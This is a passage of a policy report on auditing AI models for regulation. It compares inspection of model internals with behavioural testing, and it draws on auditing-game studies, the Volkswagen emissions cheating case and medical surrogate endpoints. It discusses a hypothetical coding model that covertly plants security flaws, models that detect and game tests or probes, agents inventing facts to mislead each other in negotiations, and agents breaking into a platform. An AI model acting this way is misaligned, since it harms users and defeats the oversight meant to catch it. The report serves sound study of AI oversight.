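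The researchers then asked a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which changes to a prompt would affect the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the English descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool than from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The English descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which a change did affect the behaviour.

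Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better with planted behaviours because an auditor can look for ideas that appear in the activations but not in the conversation. Here the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place. However, they tested only tools that read activations. They excluded activation patching because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The models were also not concealing anything. B's objective might well produce activations that look out of place in a request for ordinary code, which would give an auditor a better chance with B than with Gemma's mistake.

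Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because crude training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the models from Pando and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's. One was so prone to answering yes or no that it gave no explanation when asked for one, which made it harder to audit. Pando's results for models with no explanation training may therefore understate what an auditor could learn by questioning a less damaged model. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models more gently with the same rules, the logit lens improved most on those that had recovered most of their general ability.

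They then planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. How natural a model seemed had no consistent relationship with how easy its bias was to find. A white-box tool found more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the sex bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. White-box tools improved on questioning alone for the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. So a regulator can't subtract a fixed amount from the success rates in auditing games to estimate how well the same tools would work on a natural objective.

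How much this matters for B depends on where its objective came from. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models are a reasonable stand-in for a malicious developer's, since such a developer could also train a model to behave differently under test. If someone at the company gave B its objective on purpose, the auditing games are fairly close to the regulator's problem. If B acquired the objective by accident, nobody yet has a confirmed case of that kind to compare the two methods on.

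## Where does the comparison with human minds hold, and where does it fail?

Courts judge people by their conduct partly because people have rights over their own minds, thoughts are hard to prove, and many thoughts never lead to action. An AI model differs from a person on all three points, but not every difference favours inspection. B, the coding model that plants security flaws in its customers' files, has no recognised right to refuse an auditor access to its internals, but the auditor may still be unable to tell what B's activations mean or whether B will act on them.

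### Rights over a mind

Mendlow relies on a right of mental integrity, which is still partly a proposal even for human beings. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) note that legal scholars have only recently argued for recognising one alongside the older right to bodily integrity. Models have no such right, and developers rewrite their weights throughout training and remove unwanted tendencies when they can. This is close to what the imaginary device in Mendlow's argument does to people with malevolent intentions.

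Refusing to license B would also not be a punishment. The regulator would be keeping a product off the market, as it might with an unsafe drug, and the company would bear the loss. Companies do have rights, and A's makers could justly complain if a faulty probe kept their honest model off the market. A more accurate probe would resolve that complaint, but it would not meet Mendlow's objection, which applies even when an intention is fully proved.

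Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts sometimes require proof of what a defendant was actually thinking in order to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant understood that he was putting people in fear. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that without such a rule, people might censor their own lawful speech because they were unsure what the law allowed. Ayres and Balkin point out that current AI programs have no political liberty to protect and do not censor themselves in this way, so they would hold the programs to objective standards.

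Audits of a model's internals can still deter the people who build it from useful work, though. If a company could lose its licence over any trace of "sabotage" in a model's activations, its engineers might train the next model to know less about security flaws, which would make it worse at repairing them.

Some philosophers think models might one day have rights. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses "thought logging", which would record an AI system's beliefs and goals over time. He writes that few people think current systems have privacy rights, but that conscious and reflective systems may eventually exist. Logging their thoughts might then violate their privacy, and people would have to weigh this against the benefits for human safety. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports a related argument by Long, Sebo and Sims and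 by Bradley and Saad, that many recommended safety practices would be ethically fraught if models turned out to have interests. For example, many standard evaluations deceive the model about its situation. So if models did have interests, a regulator would not necessarily respect them better by testing behaviour instead of inspecting internals.

The people who use a model have a clearer claim to privacy. Chalmers notes that logging a system's thoughts while somebody is using it could affect that person's privacy too. An auditor who reads B's activations on real customers' files is also handling those files. But a monitor that reads only B's text has the same problem, so this is a reason to be careful with real data with either method.

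### Copying a model and running it again

An auditor who has B's weights and a log of its inputs can rerun the same job as often as necessary and save every activation, even months after the sabotage. A court can't replay a crime, and the brain scanner in the suitcase experiment had to be running when a participant decided. Gervais and Nay suggest that regulators require logs, records of which model version was running, and reviews after incidents.

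Caputo (2026) makes an ambitious case for this kind of openness in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a paper on the law that governs how government agencies make decisions. When a claims examiner refuses someone a disability benefit, nobody can verify that her stated reasons are what led her to refuse. She may not know herself, since psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced their judgments. Caputo argues that this opacity is a main reason officials must produce so many records, explanations and replies to objections. Changing the federal air quality standard for fine particles, a single number, took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble, but all this paperwork shows only what officials say they considered.

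If a model had made the decision, interpretability might show whether it had really considered an alternative a member of the public had proposed, or whether its activations matched a pattern associated with pretext. A court could check that experts had done this analysis properly, much as it now checks an agency's scientific work. Caputo hopes this could eventually let agencies drop some of their paperwork. But he calls this part of his proposal speculative and says current techniques give limited insight into large models. The reforms he thinks agencies could already adopt rely mostly on documents, evaluations and monitoring.

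Caputo is right that we can inspect a model in ways that nobody can inspect an official. However, a model's activations are much easier to read than to explain, as Mahale's conflicting explanations of one small model showed. Much of the advantage also comes from being able to repeat a model's decision, which doesn't require looking inside it. In an ordinary behavioural test, an auditor can have a model decide the same case thousands of times with only the claimant's age changed, whereas nobody can make the claims examiner forget a case and decide it again.

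It is also uncertain how many resources auditing will require. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if these rise in step with the complexity of the models. He argues that checking a decision generally takes less work than making it, and that auditors can automate and reuse their checks. This is plausible for behavioural tests, but some methods for inspecting internals are still impractical on the largest models.

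### Which activations would count as knowledge or intent?

Even an auditor who can see every activation in a model has no agreed way to translate them into the concepts that courts use. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests a possible translation, in which evidence that a model foresaw a consequence of its action would correspond to knowledge, and evidence that it also treated that consequence as a reason to act would correspond to intent. However, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) warns that human concepts such as intent and mens rea may not suit AI systems.

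Even knowledge, which sounds like the simpler of the two, is hard to attribute to a model. Suppose a patient tells a medical model how many pills she has taken, and it doesn't warn her that this is an overdose. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule that a model "knows" any information in its input. Under that rule, the model knew how many pills she had taken, though perhaps not that the number was dangerous. A probe like the one Basu and colleagues used might detect the danger in the model's activations, which would suggest that it knew this too, even though its answer suggests that it didn't.

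A human doctor who noticed the overdose and ignored it might be reckless or worse, while one who carelessly failed to notice it would be negligent. Before anyone can apply that distinction to the model, somebody must decide whether the input, the activations or the answer determines what the model knew, and recording more activations won't settle that.

Kuersten and Medaglia wanted researchers to produce a state of mind reliably before looking for it in the brain. This should be easier with AI models, at least for knowledge, because researchers can give a fact to one copy of a model, withhold it from another and compare the two. Intent is harder because researchers would have to plant it, and behaviours planted in auditing games may not resemble natural ones.

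### Does the model act on what it represents?

Researchers would have to follow many people over time to learn how reliably people's thoughts lead to action. In a model, an auditor can measure the connection directly, using experiments that no court could run on a defendant. Suppose an auditor finds a suspicious pattern in B's activations when B opens a customer's file. The auditor runs B 1,000 times from that point, and B plants a flaw in 300 of the runs. When the auditor suppresses the pattern for another 1,000 runs, B plants a flaw in only 10. This would be strong evidence that the pattern contributes to the sabotage, and it would give an estimate of how often B sabotages files like this one.

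But models can also represent something clearly and fail to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined whether language models recognise what the sender of a message wants, including whether they want feedback. Six models from four families represented the sender's intent clearly, but they varied in whether they acted on it. When a model did not, the researchers could change its behaviour by adding a pattern closely tied to that representation. This worked as well as an explicit instruction, although it did not always distinguish unwanted feedback from feedback in general.

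An experiment like this shows that strengthening a pattern can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model would have acted on the pattern without the intervention. To find that out, the auditor has to let the model run without interference and see what it does, which is a behavioural test.

In one respect, a model's internal states are a better guide to future conduct than a person's, because its weights are fixed. Duff's intending criminal might change his mind, but B will keep its objective unless somebody retrains it. B's behaviour may still vary with its inputs, but the underlying tendency will remain for the right input to trigger.

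Gervais and Nay tested whether an AI agent would also stick to a goal within a single task. In 50 trials, they told it to build a small web server with a login system and obstructed it with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Courts would treat such persistence in a person as evidence of purpose. But it is weak evidence about hidden objectives, because the agent was pursuing a task it had just been given.

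### Whose state of mind matters?

If nobody can say whether a model has intent, a court could look at the company instead. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a public figure's crimes, and it invents several. If a journalist had published them, an American court would ask whether the journalist knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing its training data, filtering its output and testing it. Where the law requires intent, they would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could apply both rules without examining the model's internals.

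Gervais and Nay also want people to answer for what models do, and they compare models to animals. When a dog bites someone, a court may hold the owner strictly liable if the owner knew the dog was unusually dangerous, without asking what the dog intended. Gervais and Nay think courts can go further with AI, because they can trace a system's conduct to the choices of the people who designed it. That is true of an objective somebody gave B on purpose. If B acquired its objective by accident during training, there may be no such choice, and B's makers would be more like the dog's owner.

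O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and impose legal duties on AI agents, though without necessarily giving them rights. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that. They acknowledge that enslaved people are the troubling historical example of beings with duties and no rights. They reject slavery as a model and wonder whether society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

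O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways to handle crimes that require a state of mind. A court could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions and circumstances, from its written reasoning, or eventually from interpretability. Legislators could also create versions of these crimes with no mental element. For example, an agent would commit "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime, if it made a false statement to obtain someone's property and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. They do not commit to any of these options, but they say that whether an agent makes harmful false statements matters more than whether it is morally culpable.

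Kolt and colleagues point out that the risks covered by California's SB 53 include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Theft requires intent, as Morissette's case showed, so an official applying this definition might have to decide what the equivalent of intent is in a model. Evidence from the model's internals could be relevant, but so could its instructions and actions.

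### What could an audit of internals prove about a company?

An audit could help prove that a company was reckless in releasing a model. Suppose an auditor tells B's makers before release that a probe and a patching experiment both point to sabotage. If they release B without investigating, the auditor's report is evidence of what they knew. The findings would not have to be conclusive, because a person can be reckless about a risk without being certain of the harm.

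Behavioural evidence can serve the same purpose. In a second experiment by Gervais and Nay, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and consistently misled each other without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits. A company that read these results and then used similar agents in real negotiations could hardly claim not to know that they might mislead people.

An audit of internals is less useful for showing what the developer wanted. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts infer this from the goals that engineers gave a system. Rewards designed to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, while a goal of maximising user engagement at all costs might suggest recklessness or negligence. But an investigator would usually find such goals more easily in the training code and company records than in the weights. If B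 acquired its objective by accident, finding the objective would reveal nothing about what its makers wanted.

A customer suing over B's sabotage could also argue that B was a defective product. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Activation patching might identify a part of B that causes it to write flawed code, and retraining might show that a safer version was possible. This evidence could help the customer if the company argued that all coding models make such mistakes and nobody could have prevented them. The customer might not have to prove that B had a hidden objective, because a model without one can still be defective if it makes too many mistakes.

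A company that never inspects its models will not know what an inspection would have found, which makes recklessness harder to prove. Negligence is easier to prove because a court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have inspected them. The answer will depend on how well the inspection methods work, since a developer is not careless for skipping an unreliable test.

Gervais and Nay would also let courts hold it against a company if the company could not explain its model's behaviour. This might encourage companies to keep better records. But nobody can yet fully explain the behaviour of a large model, so a court that took the rule literally would penalise careful and careless developers alike. It would be fairer to penalise a company for failing to keep logs it could easily have kept.

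### Can psychological words mislead a regulator?

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that words such as "trust", "values" and "intent" bring assumptions about people into AI regulation, including the assumption that behaviour reveals the same inner states in an AI system as it would in a person. The paper takes no position on whether AI systems have inner states, but it argues that behaviour which would be good evidence of, say, concern in a person is not reliable evidence of concern in a model.

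Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model. It limited their length and added settings for the chatbot's tone. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that if the company had described the problem as outputs drifting from their usual pattern, it might have noticed other remedies, such as software to detect the drift. But they concede that they cannot show this, and limiting the length of conversations makes sense under either description.

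They also criticise the EU AI Act for banning systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". They fear this wording leads officials to ask what a system intended, when they should ask what it produced and who configured it. They acknowledge that the Act partly avoids the problem because it does not require the company to have intended significant harm.

The warning is more persuasive for audits of internals. If an auditor reports that a probe found "deception" in A, a regulator may assume that A was trying to mislead someone. If the auditor instead reported, more literally, that A's activations resembled those of a model that researchers had told to lie, the regulator would be more likely to ask whether the probe had detected lying, obedience or fiction.

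Avoiding psychological words altogether would make AI systems harder to predict, though. Gervais and Nay argue that it is impractical to predict a complex system's behaviour from its mechanics, so people sensibly describe it in terms of goals. If B has the objective of keeping access to its users' computers, we should expect it to look for another way in when someone repairs the flaws it planted. Lasser-Chere and colleagues would instead say that B has "behavioural dispositions", meaning tendencies that depend on the prompt and may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. That description fits the sabotage already seen, but we can't use it to predict what B will do next.

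An auditor could test which description is better by repairing the flaws and watching what B does. If B tries another way in, "objective" is a useful word for whatever drives it. If B does nothing, the regulator has reason to prefer the narrower description. In either case, the regulator could refuse to license B because it sabotages its customers' code, without deciding whether B wants anything.

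## What changes when passing an inspection becomes a legal requirement?

When researchers try out a probe, nobody loses money if a model fails. If failing could keep a model off the market, its developer would have a strong reason to make it pass, and making the model safer might not be the cheapest way to do that. A probe's accuracy in research therefore doesn't show how accurate it would be as a legal test.

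Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once governments use it for control. For example, a school ranked by exam results can teach more mathematics or drill its pupils on the questions that usually come up. The results improve either way, so they become a worse guide to how much mathematics the pupils know.

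### Passing without being safe

Training can make internal measures less informative, so a regulator could not assume that a probe that worked on research models would work equally well on models whose developers needed to pass an inspection based on it.

Behavioural tests have the same weakness. AI companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

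Even an honest company can get an undeserved pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If a company submits ten versions, all dangerous and each with an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. For both behavioural tests and inspections, a regulator would therefore need to know about the failures as well as the pass.

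A regulator can also keep its tests secret and replace them often. This is easier with behavioural tests, because testers can write new tasks fairly quickly and later compare the scores with how the model treats real customers. There are fewer ways to read a model's internals, and nobody has validated any of them on a model confirmed to have developed a hidden objective by accident.

People who want better audits disagree about whether a legal duty would help. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test models just to reassure the public, and says strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to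 satisfy the law. Both may be right, since a law could force careless companies to do more and also give careful ones a reason to do only what it requires.

### When would a company choose to be opaque?

A company can also make itself harder to audit. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models this choice as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm's algorithm earns a fixed revenue but may harm the public, perhaps by learning to keep prices high. "Explainability" here means how easily people can identify such misconduct.

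The firm chooses the algorithm's explainability, *x*, and the probability that it complies with the rules, *p*. It wants to minimise its total cost:

*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) *m* η(*x*) *F*

*C*(*x*) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(*x*, *p*) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, 1 − *p*, the chance of an audit, *m*, the chance that an audit detects the misconduct, η(*x*), and the fine, *F*.

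The regulator chooses how often to audit. If *K* is the harm from misconduct and γ(*m*) is the cost of auditing, it minimises

(1 − *m*η(*x*)) (1 − *p*) *K* + γ(*m*).

In the basic version, the regulator decides how often to audit without knowing how explainable the algorithm is. The firm makes its algorithm more explainable than it would without audits only if a small increase in explainability lowers its compliance costs by more than it raises the expected fine.

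Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent, the chance of an audit is 50 per cent and the fine is €10 million. An audit would detect misconduct 30 per cent of the time in an opaque version of the algorithm and 60 per cent of the time in a clear version. The expected fine is €300,000 for the opaque version and €600,000 for the clear one. If nothing else changes, the firm will choose the clear version only if its savings on compliance, minus any money lost through worse performance, exceed €300,000.

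If audits work equally well on clear and opaque algorithms, this conflict disappears, and audits always encourage firms to make their algorithms more explainable. If explainability helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little, firms obscure their algorithms instead. In the extreme case where an audit can't detect anything in an ordinary algorithm, the regulator doesn't audit and the firm spends nothing on compliance or explainability.

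Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are could make matters better or worse. A regulator might take an explainable algorithm as a sign that the firm complies and audit it less often, which would reward explainability. But it might also audit explainable algorithms more often because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". This opportunism can outweigh the reward of fewer audits when fines are small and explainability helps auditors much more than it helps firms.

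The result of a behavioural test doesn't depend much on whether anyone can explain the model, so requiring such tests probably encourages explainability. The makers of A, the honest coding model, would want to understand it well enough to repair it before the test. The result of an audit of internals depends heavily on how readable the model is, so a regulator that relied on such audits alone might give companies a reason to build models that nobody can read.

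Lambin and Raizonville did not test this theoretical result on real firms. They also assume that an audit never wrongly accuses anyone. If probes were faulty, an honest company might avoid readable models to escape false alarms, or prefer them so that it could clear its name.

Lambin and Raizonville suggest that governments consider not auditing, or setting a minimum standard of explainability, when audits would lead firms to obscure their algorithms. Their own model weakens the case for not auditing, because a firm that faces no audits has no reason to spend anything on compliance. Audits could therefore make algorithms more opaque and still reduce misconduct. They acknowledge that comparing the overall welfare effects would require more specific assumptions about costs. A minimum standard is more promising, but someone would have to define and measure explainability, and Mahale's conflicting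 accounts of one small model show how difficult that would be.

They also note that making firms prove their innocence would give them a much stronger incentive to make their systems explainable. A licensing system could do this by refusing any model whose developer couldn't show it was safe. But today no developer could prove that a large model has no hidden objective, so a strict version of this rule would keep every such model off the market.

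### What regulators did after Volkswagen cheated

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that detected its official test. Two models passed the laboratory test, but when researchers at West Virginia University measured their emissions on ordinary roads in 2013, one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The researchers published the results in May 2014.

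Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical problems and recalled about half a million cars in December 2014 to update their software. Californian officials tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015 describes software that recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

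A behavioural test in realistic conditions exposed Volkswagen's cheating without anyone having to read the software first. American rules already required manufacturers to list and justify any software that made emission controls less effective in normal driving, but this requirement did not reveal the software because Volkswagen had left it out of its applications.

The European Union responded with more testing and more disclosure. Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427, from March 2016, added a road test with portable equipment to the procedure for approving new cars. Officials had been developing this test since 2011 because they already knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. A month later, Regulation (EU) 2016/646 limited nitrogen oxide emissions on the road, at first to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

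The April regulation also required manufacturers to give the approval authority a confidential file on their emission-control strategies. The file had to explain which settings the software changes, under what conditions, and which strategies are likely to be active during the official tests. It did not replace any tests, so manufacturers still had to pass in the laboratory and now also had to pass on the road.

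So the Volkswagen case supports adding inspection to testing, but not replacing one with the other. It doesn't show that inspection would have failed. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues examined the engine software and found the cheating code in hundreds of versions, though they knew roughly what to look for.

Inspecting an AI model would be harder than inspecting Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software and could have described it accurately if they had wanted to, but the makers of B, the model that plants security flaws, could do the same only if they knew about its objective. Testing B would also be harder. A portable instrument can measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions on any road, but a tester may not recognise a planted security flaw, and a language model could use many more clues than a car to detect a test.

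### Who could inspect the models?

Regulators would need auditors with enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter in an audit of internals, since an auditor needs to know something about how a model's layers fit together before patching its activations.

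Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

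Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an earlier arrangement, separate from the new one. METR could publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator that received the same redacted report would have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

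In November, OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
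| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

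Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four firms in OpenAI's safety agreement whose stated job is to analyse models' internals. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its work to find faults and improve alignment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

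The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be a poor basis for a licence because Goodfire would be judging models it had helped to improve. American law bars accounting firms from auditing public companies whose books they keep, and a regulator could similarly bar AI auditors from inspecting models they helped to improve.

The other assessors have more independence but limited access. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

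Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

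OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can set different terms for each assessor.

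Access to employees matters even in an audit of internals. A researcher who remembers an odd result from training might tell the auditor which inputs to try on B, which the auditor would not learn from a million unsorted activations. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors primarily need access to people. But he fears that auditors who share an office and staff drinks with employees will find it difficult to criticise them.

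### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) sets up a system of "independent verification organizations". A state agency must certify them by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

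The two laws create a market for audits but don't require developers to buy them. Another article, posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. The laws make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but a certificate will mean little until someone decides what the auditor has to check.

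Bauer-Kahan points to a conflict of interest when developers hire their own auditors. She says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. An AI company could similarly look for an auditor whose probes happened to clear its model. Since no method for auditing internals is standard yet, such shopping could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference in professional judgement.

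Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how large the sums could become. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Siegel-Singh also favours a common fund. A common fund would remove the direct payment, but the companies would still control access unless the law also took that decision away from them.

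Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent either. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in computing credits, which the investigators used to run a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

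There is some evidence that auditors can criticise the companies they depend on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. This is only one review, so it can't show how often auditors hold back.

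### How long would a pass last?

METR published that review on 5 November, but it assessed the risks from models that existed on 15 July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one new internal model in August or September and another in September or October. An auditor's approval of the July models would not have covered either new model.

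Further training can also make an audit out of date, because it changes the model's weights. It might remove B's objective or give A one. A certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did, so that officials could check whether a company was still running the audited model. But a full audit after every small update would be impractical, so the law would have to specify which changes were large enough to require one.

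Behavioural tests are easier to repeat, since a tester can give the same tasks to each new version. An auditor using a probe would first have to check that it still worked on the new weights. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed secure-enclave audits might eventually make this quick enough to do often. Until then, a regulator could at least rerun the behavioural tests after each significant update, as California did when Volkswagen said new software had fixed its cars.

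## For which safety claims could inspection replace testing?

Drug regulators have long allowed one kind of evidence to replace another. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, uses the term "patient-centred" for the outcomes patients care about, which are how they feel, how well they function and whether they survive. A trial that measures these outcomes can take years and need thousands of patients, so regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for them. An audit of a model's internals might similarly stand in for evidence about its behaviour. This is only an analogy, but medicine has a precise rule for when a substitution works and a well-documented case of one that failed.

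### Surrogate endpoints

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a surrogate is valid only if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let *x* be the treatment, *S*(*t*) a patient's surrogate measurements up to time *t*, and λ<sub>T</sub> the rate at which patients who have not yet had the true outcome, such as death, go on to have it. Prentice's two main conditions are

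λ<sub>T</sub>(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ<sub>T</sub>(*t*; *S*(*t*)) and λ<sub>T</sub>(*t*; *S*(*t*)) ≠ λ<sub>T</sub>(*t*).

The equation means that once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment she received does not improve their estimate of her risk. The inequality means that the surrogate helps predict the risk. A further technical condition excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out.

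A surrogate can therefore be valid for some treatments and not for others. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage is a poor surrogate for survival if a cancer drug is toxic enough to kill patients. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many surrogates would meet the conditions.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can go wrong. Doctors hoped to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks by suppressing patients' extra heartbeats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports in its final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, that 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died after an average of 10 months (8.3 per cent),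 compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent).

A regulator who looked only at heartbeats would have approved both drugs. If extra beats predicted death, and the drugs affected survival only by suppressing those beats, fewer patients should have died. The drugs must have harmed patients in some other way, which the researchers could not identify.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied. Regulators still use surrogates. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved an AI-based measure of a liver disease for use in trials, although many drugs that received accelerated approval based on surrogates never received full approval.

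### Validating an internal measure

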